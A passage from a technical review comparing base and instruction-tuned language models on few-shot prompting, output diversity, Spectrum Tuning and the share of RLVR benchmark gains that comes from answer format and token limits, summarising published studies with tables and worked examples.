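The PaLM results are several years old and come from models that few people could run. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the label reversal with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and up to eight demonstrations. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't adopt reversed labels, based mainly on a measure called the semantic override rate, which was exactly zero in every test.

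The rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do. The accuracies are more informative. In a task with two labels, every readable answer that doesn't match the true label matches the reversed one, so 100% minus the accuracy is the share of answers that followed the demonstrations. The table gives this share for the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

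| Answers that followed eight reversed demonstrations | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 58.9% | 51.6% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 45.6% | 55.3% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 39.9% | 28.4% |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 65.4% | 46.3% |

The base model followed the demonstrations more often than the tuned model in four of the five tasks, as PaLM had done. MRPC was the exception, partly because the tuned model made more ordinary mistakes there. Even with correct demonstrations, it got 35.4% of the examples wrong, compared with 28.9% for the base model.

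Neither version fully adopted the reversed labels. With correct demonstrations, both were right on about 92% of SST-2, so a complete reversal would have given a figure near 92% in the table. Both might have followed the reversed labels more often with more demonstrations. On SST-2, the base model did so in 33.6% of its answers with four demonstrations and 62.6% with eight, while the PaLM tests had used 32. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which the demonstrations contradicted. A tuned model that ignored the demonstrations could have been following the instruction.

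### False statements in the prompt

A statement can contradict a model's prior as well as a demonstration can. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put a false claim before a question, for instance that the capital of France is London. They then asked separately whether the capital was London and whether it was Paris. If $C$ is the number of cases in which both answers agreed with the claim and $M$ the number in which both agreed with the true fact, the context-following rate is

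$$\frac{C}{C + M}.$$

The experiment used only facts that the model had answered correctly without the claim, and each claim was worded in 19 ways, such as a command, a rumour or a quotation from an authority. In most pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, the base model followed the claims at least as often as the tuned one. Qwen3-8B was a clear exception, with the tuned model following them 18.1 percentage points more often. In the smallest Llama pair, the base model followed claims more often than the tuned one when they expressed certainty or doubt, but less often when they cited a source.

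Tuned models may follow false claims less because of their preference data, since raters often reward truthful answers, as they did in *Tulu 3*. This training would make a model more likely to reject a false claim about Paris but have less effect on whether it follows an unusual layout. Du and colleagues instead suggest that tuning teaches models to attend more to instructions and demonstrations in the prompt, but that would more naturally lead them to follow false claims more.

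A model is also often right to resist a false claim, but it should usually follow the format in a demonstration. The study dropped every answer other than "Yes" or "No", so its rates exclude format errors. These rates support the pattern in the reversed-label tests, where tuned models mostly give more weight to what they already know. However, the Qwen3-8B result shows that the pattern depends on how a particular model family was tuned.

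### Copying the examples too closely

A model can also rely too much on the demonstrations and repeat one of their answers. Ali and colleagues tested three small base models (GPT-2 Small, BLOOM-560M and OPT-1.3B) on three simple tasks, including turning singular nouns into plurals, and found that most of the errors were copied answers. These models had no instruction tuning, so pretraining alone can produce this behavior.

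To find the source of the copying, they had the models count the vowels in words and selected prompts where a model copied a wrong count from a demonstration. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the gap in probability between the copied and correct answers. Zeroing the weights of the strongest contributors in one layer (at most 10% of its neurons) improved results on many other tasks without retraining. The same neurons therefore seem to cause copying in different tasks.

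Tuned models copy too, although the best recent figures are for copying from a model's own reasoning. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) took GSM8K problems that three small tuned models had solved, changed only the answer in each written solution to a wrong number, and had the model give its final answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B copied the wrong number in 92.4% of cases, Llama-3.2-1B in 91.1% and Gemma-2-2B in 57.4%. When Liu instead cut the solution off before the answer, Qwen's accuracy rose from 7.6% to 39.9%, so it could do some of the remaining arithmetic but mostly didn't when there was a number to copy.

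The wording around the number mattered as well as its position. Qwen copied a wrong number 89.3% of the time after "the answer is" but only 20.6% of the time after "Note:". The cue for copying was therefore that the number was presented as an answer, as answers are in a few-shot prompt.

Liu found the same shortcut in Qwen's base model. Having the correct answer in the solution raised the base model's accuracy by 73 points and the tuned model's by 92. But even with the whole solution intact, the base model was right only 75.5% of the time, while the tuned model was always right. The answer's presence thus accounted for 97% of the base model's accuracy with the full solution and 92% of the tuned model's. The larger point gain after tuning may therefore reflect a more reliable answer format rather than a stronger tendency to copy.

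These results may not carry over to demonstrations. Copying the last number in a model's own solution usually works because that number is usually its answer. Copying the answer from a demonstration about another customer's café order usually gives the wrong answer for the new order. To see how tuning affects copying from demonstrations, researchers could give the same few-shot prompts to each published stage of Olmo 3 and count the wrong answers that match a demonstration. They would need to report that count as a share of all outputs as well as of the errors.

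## Generating new items from examples: fit, validity and variety

Some few-shot prompts have no single correct answer. Suppose the café's owner wants realistic orders for testing the till and gives a model three real ones as demonstrations. "Two juices and a bagel" would be an acceptable fourth order, and so would thousands of others. The same is true when a teacher wants new questions in the style of an old exam, or a researcher wants to predict how a particular person will answer the next survey question. In these tasks the demonstrations are samples from a distribution, and the model has to generate more samples from it. A model can fail even if each output is acceptable on its own, for example by generating "two coffees and a bagel" 80 times out of 100.

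### Eliciting a skill and overriding a prior

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, separate two uses of demonstrations. In capability elicitation, the demonstrations only indicate which existing skill to apply, such as translating or classifying. In-context steerability is needed when the demonstrations contain new information, such as one person's taste. They compare steering to Bayesian reasoning, which one can write as

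$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_h p(h \mid D)\, p(y \mid h),$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $y$ is the next output and $h$ ranges over the possible sources of the examples.

Three demonstrations leave little doubt about the task when the prompt asks for a till-ready list, and each order has one correct list, so the model should put nearly all the probability on that output. Predicting a regular customer's next order is different because three visits are consistent with several habits, and each habit allows more than one order. The model should then spread probability across the possible orders and adjust it with each new example.

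Tuning could damage this in two ways. A model might start with so much probability on one source that the examples have little effect, as happened with some tuned models given reversed labels. Or it might identify the source but still put almost all its probability on one typical output.

### Base and tuned models on Spectrum Suite

To measure steerability, Sorensen and colleagues assembled Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. One task gives a traveller's past choices among flights and asks for the next choice. Others contain one person's answers to the World Values Survey, random draws from a normal distribution, or haikus. For the output $y_k$ that follows $k$ examples, the loss is

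$$-\log p_\theta(y_k \mid z, y_0, \dots, y_{k-1}),$$

where $z$ is a description of the task. (The prompt also includes any inputs, such as the survey questions.) The researchers averaged this over different numbers of examples, up to as many as fitted in 1,024 tokens. Where the answers came from a small set, they also measured how often the model's most likely answer was right.

The comparison covered the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The base models received plain text with the labels "Description:", "Input:" and "Output:". The tuned models received that prompt and two chat versions, one with a long explanation that the model should imitate a possibly random process and return only the output. Each tuned model was scored only on its best prompt, which was plain text for Llama and the long explanation for Gemma and Qwen. This selection favours the tuned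 models, so a poor choice of template is unlikely to explain all of their losses.

| Tuned model compared with base | Significantly worse | No significant difference | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, steering tasks (76 comparisons) | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss, free-text steering tasks (144) | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy, capability tasks (24) | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The published counts in the first and third rows each add up to one less than the total. Two of the seven gains on steering tasks came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what preference tuning trains. The capability tasks were eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, in the same few-shot format. Tuning rarely hurt performance on these, so the tuned models had not lost the general ability to use demonstrations.

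A count of significant changes doesn't show how large they were, but exact scores are available for the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues held out for testing. On those tasks, the tuned model was less accurate in 9 of 15 comparisons, but the average difference was almost exactly zero. One of the five tasks is predicting chatbot preferences, so these results may make tuning look somewhat better than it is.

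### What a higher loss means

The losses changed much more than the accuracies. The table shows results for individual answers to the World Values Survey, with up to 21 examples. Calibration error is the average gap, across ten probability bands, between the probability a model gave an answer and how often the answer was right.

| | Gemma, base → tuned | Qwen, base → tuned | Llama, base → tuned |
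|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% → 40.4% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 41.6% → 39.4% |
| Loss | 1.50 → 4.10 | 1.74 → 4.35 | 1.57 → 1.76 |
| Calibration error | 0.015 → 0.223 | 0.020 → 0.191 | 0.012 → 0.024 |

Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 1.50 means the base Gemma model typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 22%. The tuned model typically gave it less than 2%, yet the two models' top choices were right almost equally often.

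Overconfidence can produce this pattern. Suppose two hypothetical models each choose correctly 40% of the time among four options. One assigns 40% probability to its top option and 20% to each of the others, for an average loss of 1.33. The other assigns 97% to its top option and 1% to each of the others, for an average loss of 2.78. A program that always takes the most likely answer would be right 40% of the time with either model.

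Format can also raise the loss, which covers the whole output and so goes up if a model assigns probability to extra words or a different spelling. Another of Sorensen and colleagues' tests helps separate the two causes, although it used no demonstrations. They calculated the probability of each permitted answer, rescaled these to add up to one, and compared the result with a target distribution, in most cases one of real people's answers. The rescaling removes any probability on outputs in the wrong form. The tuned models were nonetheless further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons, so format can't be the whole explanation.

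One dataset in this test has models name the color of a ball drawn at random from an urn with, for example, 1 red, 2 blue, 4 orange and 6 yellow balls. A model that always answers "yellow" picks the most likely color, but it should answer "yellow" only 46% of the time. On these tasks, tuning raised the share of probability on permitted answers, before the rescaling, from just half to over 90%, but it made the distribution over those answers worse.

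The effect was weaker for Llama. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the tuned Gemma and Qwen models had a higher loss than their base models in all 50 comparisons, but the tuned Llama model did in only 11 of 25. It was also better calibrated than its base model on four of the five held-out tasks. Llama's tuning may have been gentler, or the plain-text prompt may have helped. The prompt and the model family changed together, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

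On free text, the loss adds up over many tokens. For real users' messages to chatbots, it rose from 69.4 to 117 in Gemma. A model that favors tidier sentences than people write would have a slightly higher loss on most tokens. A higher loss is therefore evidence of poor fit to the source, even though a reader might see nothing wrong with any single output.

Fit can also fail in ways that are easy to see. For *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of published texts to continue. The base models continued them, but the tuned models tended to answer, summarize or rate the text, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same style. Even then, most models drifted towards a more informational style in English, although some stayed very close to the original.

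### Valid outputs and distinct outputs

For generation, Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks whose outputs a program can check, such as naming a color, a car brand or a prime number. They sampled 100 outputs per prompt and calculated three measures:

- *Validity* is the share of outputs that meet the task's requirements.
- *Uniqueness* is the number of distinct valid outputs divided by the number of valid outputs.
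- *Yield* is the number of distinct valid outputs, which equals 100 × validity × uniqueness.

They used three kinds of prompt, two of which contained demonstrations. The table shows the mean yield across the three model families.

| Mean yield | Description only | Three demonstrations | Description and three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |

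With only a description, less than 20% of the base models' outputs were valid. Demonstrations helped them greatly, and adding a description helped further. The tuned models produced valid outputs more than 70% of the time in every setting, but repeated themselves so often that their yield with demonstrations was about half that of the base models. Without demonstrations, the tuned models had the higher yield, mostly because of Llama, which had a yield of 24, compared with 5 or 6 for Gemma and Qwen.

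An invented café example shows how more valid outputs can give fewer distinct ones. Suppose there are 100 acceptable orders. The base model produces an acceptable order 60% of the time and spreads that probability evenly, so each order has a 0.6% chance. The tuned model produces an acceptable order 95% of the time, but five favourites have a 15% chance each and the other 95 orders share the remaining 20%, or about 0.21% each. An order with probability $p$ appears at least once in 100 outputs with probability $1-(1-p)^{100}$. The expected yields are

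$$\text{base: } 100\,(1 - 0.994^{100}) \approx 45,$$

$$\text{tuned: } 5\,(1 - 0.85^{100}) + 95\,(1 - 0.9979^{100}) \approx 5 + 18 = 23.$$

Uniqueness is about 75% (45/60) for the base model and about 24% (23/95) for the tuned model. The tuned model made far fewer errors but produced about half as many usable test orders.

Uniqueness alone can mislead because, unlike yield, it falls as validity rises. If 95% of the base model's outputs in this example were valid and their spread stayed even, its yield would rise to about 61, but its uniqueness would drop to 65% because more valid draws produce more repeats.

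The 22 tasks also limit what the averages can show. There are only seven days of the week and 25 primes below 100, so even a perfect model would score low on some tasks. The program counted two outputs as duplicates only if they matched exactly, so "Utah" and "UT" count as two outputs in a task that accepts either names or abbreviations of US states, and mixing formats raises the yield.

A test with human judges suggests the result extends beyond short lists. Annotators marked Gemma's responses to 200 open-ended prompts as valid or invalid, and another model identified duplicates. With four example conversations in its prompt, the base model gave valid responses more than 40% of the time. This was a lower rate than the tuned model's, but the base model still had the higher yield.

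### Which training reduces variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 to find the stages at which variety falls. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. They did not study the effect of demonstrations. The table shows the change at each stage for a reasoning model (Think) and a model that answers directly (Instruct).

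| Change, as a percentage of the base model's variety | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both models went through the same kinds of training, but their largest losses came at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Two other models wrote all the reasoning traces for Think's supervised stage, while Instruct's data came from more sources. Instruct also started from Think's supervised checkpoint, so its −38% reflects both a partial recovery and its own data. Models that had only reinforcement learning after pretraining kept 93% of the variety on average.

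Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those did no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the decline in variety remained on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable requirements, and 57% to 64% remained on mathematics. Less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a coding test, so narrower output can be an improvement in code even though it can be a loss in writing.

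The loss of variety is clearer in stories and reviews. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared matched pairs of base and tuned models on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The tuned models' stories were much less varied, and in most settings their variety fell further as the models got larger. In *EPSVec* (2026), a tuned model's film reviews had far fewer distinct three-word openings than real ones. A classifier trained on real reviews also identified the sentiment of the tuned model's reviews more accurately than that of real reviews, which often mix praise and criticism. Each generated review may have been valid, but the set lacked the difficult cases. In the café example, the equivalent would be a set of test orders in which no customer changes the quantity partway through.

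### How Spectrum Tuning works

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy changes what the model learns to predict from a few-shot sequence. It starts from a base model and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a task from the training part of Spectrum Suite, with its description and a set of examples from the same source.
2. Shuffle the examples, so their order carries no information.
3. Write the description, then each input and output in turn, with an end token after every output. In 20% of cases, leave out the description.
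4. Compute the loss on every output and its end token, but not on the description or inputs. If there is no description, skip the first output too, because nothing indicates what it should be.
5. Update the weights, and go through the data only once.

For $n$ examples with inputs $x_j$ and outputs $y_j$, the loss with a description is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j, \text{end} \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j).$$

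To predict the first output well, the model has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description. To predict later outputs, it has to adjust to the examples it has already seen. Ordinary instruction tuning, by contrast, puts no loss on the demonstrations. The end tokens also teach the model to stop after one item.

The table gives mean yields for the standard method and for versions that change one part of it.

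| Version | Description only | Three demonstrations | Description and three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Loss on the first output only | 37.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Loss on the last output only | 17.1 | 35.4 | 39.6 |
| Starting from the tuned model | 33.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

Tuning improved most on the base models when the prompt contained only a description, raising yield from 5.8 to 36.7. Training only on the first output gave the same benefit with these prompts, but with three demonstrations it produced a lower yield than the base models. This supports the idea that a model learns to use examples by predicting outputs that follow them.

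The last row suggests that ordinary tuning hides variety rather than destroying it. About 39,000 training sequences were enough to double the tuned models' yield with demonstrations and bring it close to the standard method's.

Another version was trained on 3,900 sequences from capability benchmarks, where each question has one correct answer. With three demonstrations, its yield was 21.2, about the same as the tuned models', while training on an equal amount of Spectrum Suite data gave 35.5. The format and loss were the same, so training on single-answer questions can reduce variety without any preference tuning or reinforcement learning. When the prompt also had a description, the yields were nearly equal, at 39.5 and 40.8.

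On held-out steering tasks, Spectrum Tuning mostly preserved the base models' ability without adding much to it. Accuracy improved in 3 of 15 comparisons, fell in 2 and did not change significantly in the other 10, although the multiple-choice loss improved in 14. The method also doesn't produce a good chat model. Gemma scored 40.7% on IFEval after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 43.6% for the base model and 80.6% for the ordinary tuned model. In the human evaluation, the Spectrum-tuned model often ignored requirements such as "In five words".

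### A base generator with a tuned editor

Variety and validity can also come from two separate models. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for few-shot synthetic data generation, which turns a handful of examples into a training set. A base model is prompted with three examples and writes many new items independently. A tuned model then edits each item, with instructions to correct errors and remove ambiguity without changing the theme.

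In one example, the base model wrote a problem about 45 pupils who need buses that hold 23 each. Its answer was one bus, with the other 22 pupils riding in the school's van, which the question had not mentioned. The tuned model, acting as editor, made the problem usable by adding to the question that the school might have no other vehicle and changing the answer to two buses.

Zhu and colleagues first compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B as generators. The base model wrote more varied grade-school mathematics problems. The average similarity in meaning between two problems was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the tuned one, on a measure with a maximum of 1. The base model also wrote more varied emails and newsgroup posts, even though the researchers sampled it at a lower temperature, which normally reduces variety. On a coding task, the base model's output was less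 varied (0.468, against 0.389 for the tuned model) because it repeated phrases from the examples.

As a test of quality, GPT-4o had to pick out each generated item when it was mixed with three real ones. In most of the domains, it failed more often on the tuned model's items than on the base model's. But this test can reward copying. The base model did better on the coding task because it repeated real phrases.

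Prompting the tuned model differently didn't reliably close the gap in variety. When GPT-4o generated mathematics problems, assigning it a different persona for each one lowered the similarity from 0.427 to 0.308, about the base model's level. Zhu and colleagues found that much of this variety was in incidental details. Changing the demonstrations for every call raised the similarity to 0.463.

Finally, to check whether the data could train another model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on each set of problems and tested it on 500 questions from GSM8K.

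| Source of training problems | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 70B, tuned | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Llama 70B, base | 22.4% |
| GSM8K's own training set | 26.6% |
| Llama 70B base, edited by tuned Llama 70B | 29.8% |
| Llama 70B base, edited by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

Zhu and colleagues report an improvement of 101% over data from tuned models alone, but that figure compares the last row with the first, so it includes the benefit of switching from Llama to GPT-4o. With the same tuned model in both roles, the gain was 67% for Llama and 60% for GPT-4o. Gains this large are convincing with 500 questions, but sampling error could account for the all-Llama version's three-point lead over GSM8K's own training set.

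## Reinforcement learning: where the answer is written and how examples affect it

Variety matters little when a question has one correct answer and a program checks it, as in RLVR. The program can reward only an answer that it finds, so training also rewards the model for writing its answer in the expected place. For mathematics problems, that place is usually inside a typesetting command that draws a box around the final answer. A model may therefore score higher after RLVR because it solves more problems, but also because it boxes more answers or finishes within the token limit more often. Demonstrations can also show a model where to put its answer, but they often lower the accuracy of models that reason at length.

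### The same outputs under two extractors

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of RLVR's gain comes from where the model writes its answer. Lyu took published pairs of a base model and the model trained directly from it with RLVR, generated outputs from both, and scored each output with two extractors. One came from public evaluation code. The other, the fixed extractor, applies the same rules to both models. It accepts an answer in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or as a letter alone on a line, and counts an output as wrong if it finds no answer.

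Let $A_h$ be a model's accuracy according to the public extractor and $A_\omega$ its accuracy according to the fixed one. The reported gain and the fixed-extractor gain are

$$g_{\text{rep}} = A_h^{\text{RLVR}} - A_h^{\text{base}}, \qquad g_{\text{fix}} = A_\omega^{\text{RLVR}} - A_\omega^{\text{base}}.$$

The format gain is the difference between them, and the format share is the fraction of the reported gain that it makes up:

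$$D = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}, \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{D}{g_{\text{rep}}}.$$

One test compared Qwen2.5-7B with its RLVR version from the SimpleRL-Zoo release on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science exam. For a question about a runner's average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The RLVR model ended with the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gave credit only to the RLVR model. Over all 500 questions, the gain was 30.6 percentage points with that extractor and 9.8 with the fixed extractor. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

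The remaining 9.8-point gain is probably an overestimate. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs and 7 of the RLVR model's. Many of the 56 gave the full text of an option on its own line, which the fixed extractor doesn't accept. Another public extractor, from the Qwen2.5-Math project, also takes letters from running text. It found the correct answer in 43 of the 56 outputs, and with it the gain was only 1.0 point. With a fourth extractor, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", the same outputs showed a loss of 1.8 points.

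### How much of the gain is format

Lyu's main result covers four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, tested on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. All four pairs involved RLVR training on mathematics, so a gain on these tests would normally suggest broader improvement. Lyu kept the 46 comparisons in which the public extractor found a clear gain and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's outputs. The reported gain averaged 22.5 points and the fixed-extractor gain averaged 4.0, a format share of 82%. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowers the share to 75%.

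Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules might have produced the result. As a check, language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key or which model had written each one. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%. The readings matched the fixed extractor's on 98.6% of the responses in which it had found an answer. Where it had found none, the RLVR models were right more often than the base models, so the real gain from RLVR was somewhat larger under these readings than under the extractor.

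The main cause was a change in where the models put their answers. Among outputs with an answer the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from the RLVR models. On questions where neither model reached the token limit, the figures were 34.7% and 81.9%. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both kinds of model already boxed at least 96% of these answers, and extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain. The RLVR models had extended the use of boxes from mathematics to multiple-choice questions.

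Neither of Lyu's two main prompts contained demonstrations. The first asked for a single letter in a box. The second did not specify a format, although one base model's chat template added a request for a box. The format share was 79% with the first prompt and 86% with the second. The study is therefore evidence about output-format errors, but not directly about few-shot prompting. If examples with boxed answers led a base model to box its own, the format gain would shrink.

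The format share can also miss some effects of format. In an MMLU pilot with a third prompt, the share was only 31% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version. The fixed extractor's results were as follows, split into readability $r$ and accuracy among readable outputs $a$.

| | Readable, $r$ | Accuracy among readable, $a$ | Score, $r \times a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 54.8% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
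| RLVR | 75.8% | 56.7% | 43.0% |

The fixed-extractor gain was 12.4 points. The rise in $r$ alone would have added 11.7 points if $a$ had stayed at 55.8%. Most of the gain that Lyu's formula does not count as format gain therefore came from the model stating a readable answer more often.

The result may not hold for larger models. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with a different recipe, DAPO, the format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for a box, and the DAPO model rarely used one when the prompt didn't. The two models therefore differed little in where they wrote their answers. One pair of models isn't enough to tell whether the size, the recipe or the base model caused the different result.

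The 82% also depends on using extractors that look for a boxed answer first. For the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which can fall back on letters in the text, the share was 56%. Lyu chose which extractors to apply to these tests and did not repeat the developers' own evaluations, so the percentage can't be used to correct their published scores. Similar errors could still affect those scores. At least 13 of the 17 published results of this kind that Lyu surveyed came from answers a program extracted from generated text.

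### One example before reinforcement learning

A demonstration can provide some of the format gain without any training. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested this on GSM8K. Their models were already instruction-tuned, so the results describe further tuning, not the step from a base model. The strict extractor read only the number after four hash signs. The lenient one used that number if present and otherwise the last number in the output. The table gives results for three prompts.

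| Model and prompt | Strict score before → after RLVR | Format gain | Gain with lenient extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, default | 11.1 → 75.4 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reworded | 54.4 → 74.5 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one example | 55.5 → 72.3 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, default | 10.2 → 41.5 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, reworded | 36.9 → 40.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, one example | 39.7 → 43.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

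Adding one example to the prompt raised Qwen's starting score by 44 points, more than two-thirds of the 64 points that RLVR added under the default prompt. Rewording the prompt worked almost as well, so the example had little advantage over a better instruction. With the example, RLVR's gain from format fell from 59.7 points to 13.1, while its gain under lenient scoring stayed nearly the same. Format still made up almost 80% of the smaller total gain.

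Chang and colleagues tested whether the reward caused the format gain by removing the hash signs from its requirements and rewarding correct answers wherever they appeared. Qwen's average strict gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. They also had people judge a sample of responses from before and after ordinary RLVR. The judges found a gain in correct answers of about 2 to 5 points, compared with a strict gain of 64.3. The sample was too small to establish that the answers had improved, since the interval ran from −27 to +30 points.

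A format learned in this way can override a later instruction, as it did after Ren and colleagues' supervised training on boxed solutions. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers, then asked it to put them after four hash signs. Before the training, 95.45% of its outputs followed that instruction. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. Almost all the outputs that no longer followed the instruction had a boxed answer instead. In a similar test of JSON and XML with OLMo 2, the choice of training format changed how often the model used the requested format by less than one point.

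A model can also write a wrong answer after the requested marker. Chang and colleagues tested another version of the model, which had learned to use the hash signs, on MATH-500. In 67 of its 500 responses, the box contained the right value but the value after the hash signs was wrong. In one response, the model worked out −50 and then reported 50.

### Starting scores that were too low

If an evaluation misses many of a model's answers before RLVR, any later gain looks larger than it is. In the 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores, and in several cases the trained model scored below the original model's official or standardized result. The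 essay's suggested fixes include clearer answer formats, better answer extraction, the recommended sampling temperature, an equal token limit, and few-shot prompts to help the model follow the format.

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model's starting score is disputed. Graphcore Research's note on *Spurious Rewards* lists it as 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% in a standardized evaluation. Measured from the higher starting score, the gains are 6.5 points for random rewards and 14.2 for correct ones.

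The subtraction assumes that the better evaluation would raise only the starting score. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong discussion pointed out that this evaluation might add 15 points to both models' scores, which would leave the gain unchanged. The essay's authors agreed that researchers should ideally test all models in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. Lyu's study makes this kind of comparison with other models, and its results support the concern about multiple-choice tests but not about GSM8K or MATH-500.

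The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* kept both of its main gains. A follow-up post by the same researchers, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that changing only the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. The follow-up is not a direct rebuttal, and this result fits the essay's argument, because changing the prompt does not change the model.

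*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three possible explanations, other than format, for why random rewards seemed to work: the training algorithm may strengthen a habit the model already has, such as reasoning in code; the model may have seen the test before; or the gains may depend on how strong the model is to begin with. Some direct evidence supports the second explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. The review treats the question as open.

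### Finishing within the token limit

RLVR can also raise a score by making a model reach its answer before the token limit more often. Let $f$ be the share of outputs that finish and $c$ the share of finished outputs that are correct. The score is $f \times c$, and its change is

$$\underbrace{(f_{\text{RL}} - f_{\text{base}})\,c_{\text{RL}}}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{base}}\,(c_{\text{RL}} - c_{\text{base}})}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

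If a hypothetical model finishes half its outputs and gets 60% of those right, it scores 30%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 65% of those right, so it scores 52%. Finishing more outputs accounts for 19.5 points of the 22-point gain, and getting more of the finished outputs right accounts for the other 2.5.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, applied this split to 20 published models on physics and mathematics problems and separated out a third part, reach, for problems that only one of the two models could solve in eight finished attempts. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change, with gains and losses both counted as positive. The match with Lyu's 82% is a coincidence. The share was 71% in physics and 92% on MATH-500, where a finished solution was usually already right.

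Much of the gain from finishing within the token limit disappeared when the starting models had a higher limit. On problems where RLVR had helped at 4,000 tokens, raising the limit to 64,000 increased the starting models' accuracy from 44% to 80%, while the RLVR models had reached 68% at 4,000. On problems chosen in the same way at 8,000 tokens, the starting models' accuracy rose from 38% to 59%, compared with 65% for the RLVR models.

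Reliability mattered more when the limit was less restrictive. For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics solutions at the limit used in training. In this group, reliability added an average of 3.2 points in physics, while finishing added 0.2. For the other four, finishing added 7.8 points and reliability added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of problems.

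Some of the gain in reliability may also come from better answer formatting. Yang's study examined 40 problems that the starting model solved in only one to four of eight attempts and the RLVR model solved more often. In 12 of them, the solutions marked correct and those marked incorrect differed only in the form of the answer or in how the program graded it.

All 20 starting models had already learned to write long reasoning, so Yang's percentages do not describe RLVR on an ordinary base model. In an additional pair that did start from one, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of outputs that finished within 2,000 tokens moved in the opposite direction, falling from 98% to 65%. It fell because reinforcement learning had made the solutions longer. Unequal token limits can therefore favor either model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found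 that several well-known gains shrank or disappeared when researchers matched token budgets, prompts and dataset versions, though it still describes RLVR as effective.

### A gain that format doesn't explain

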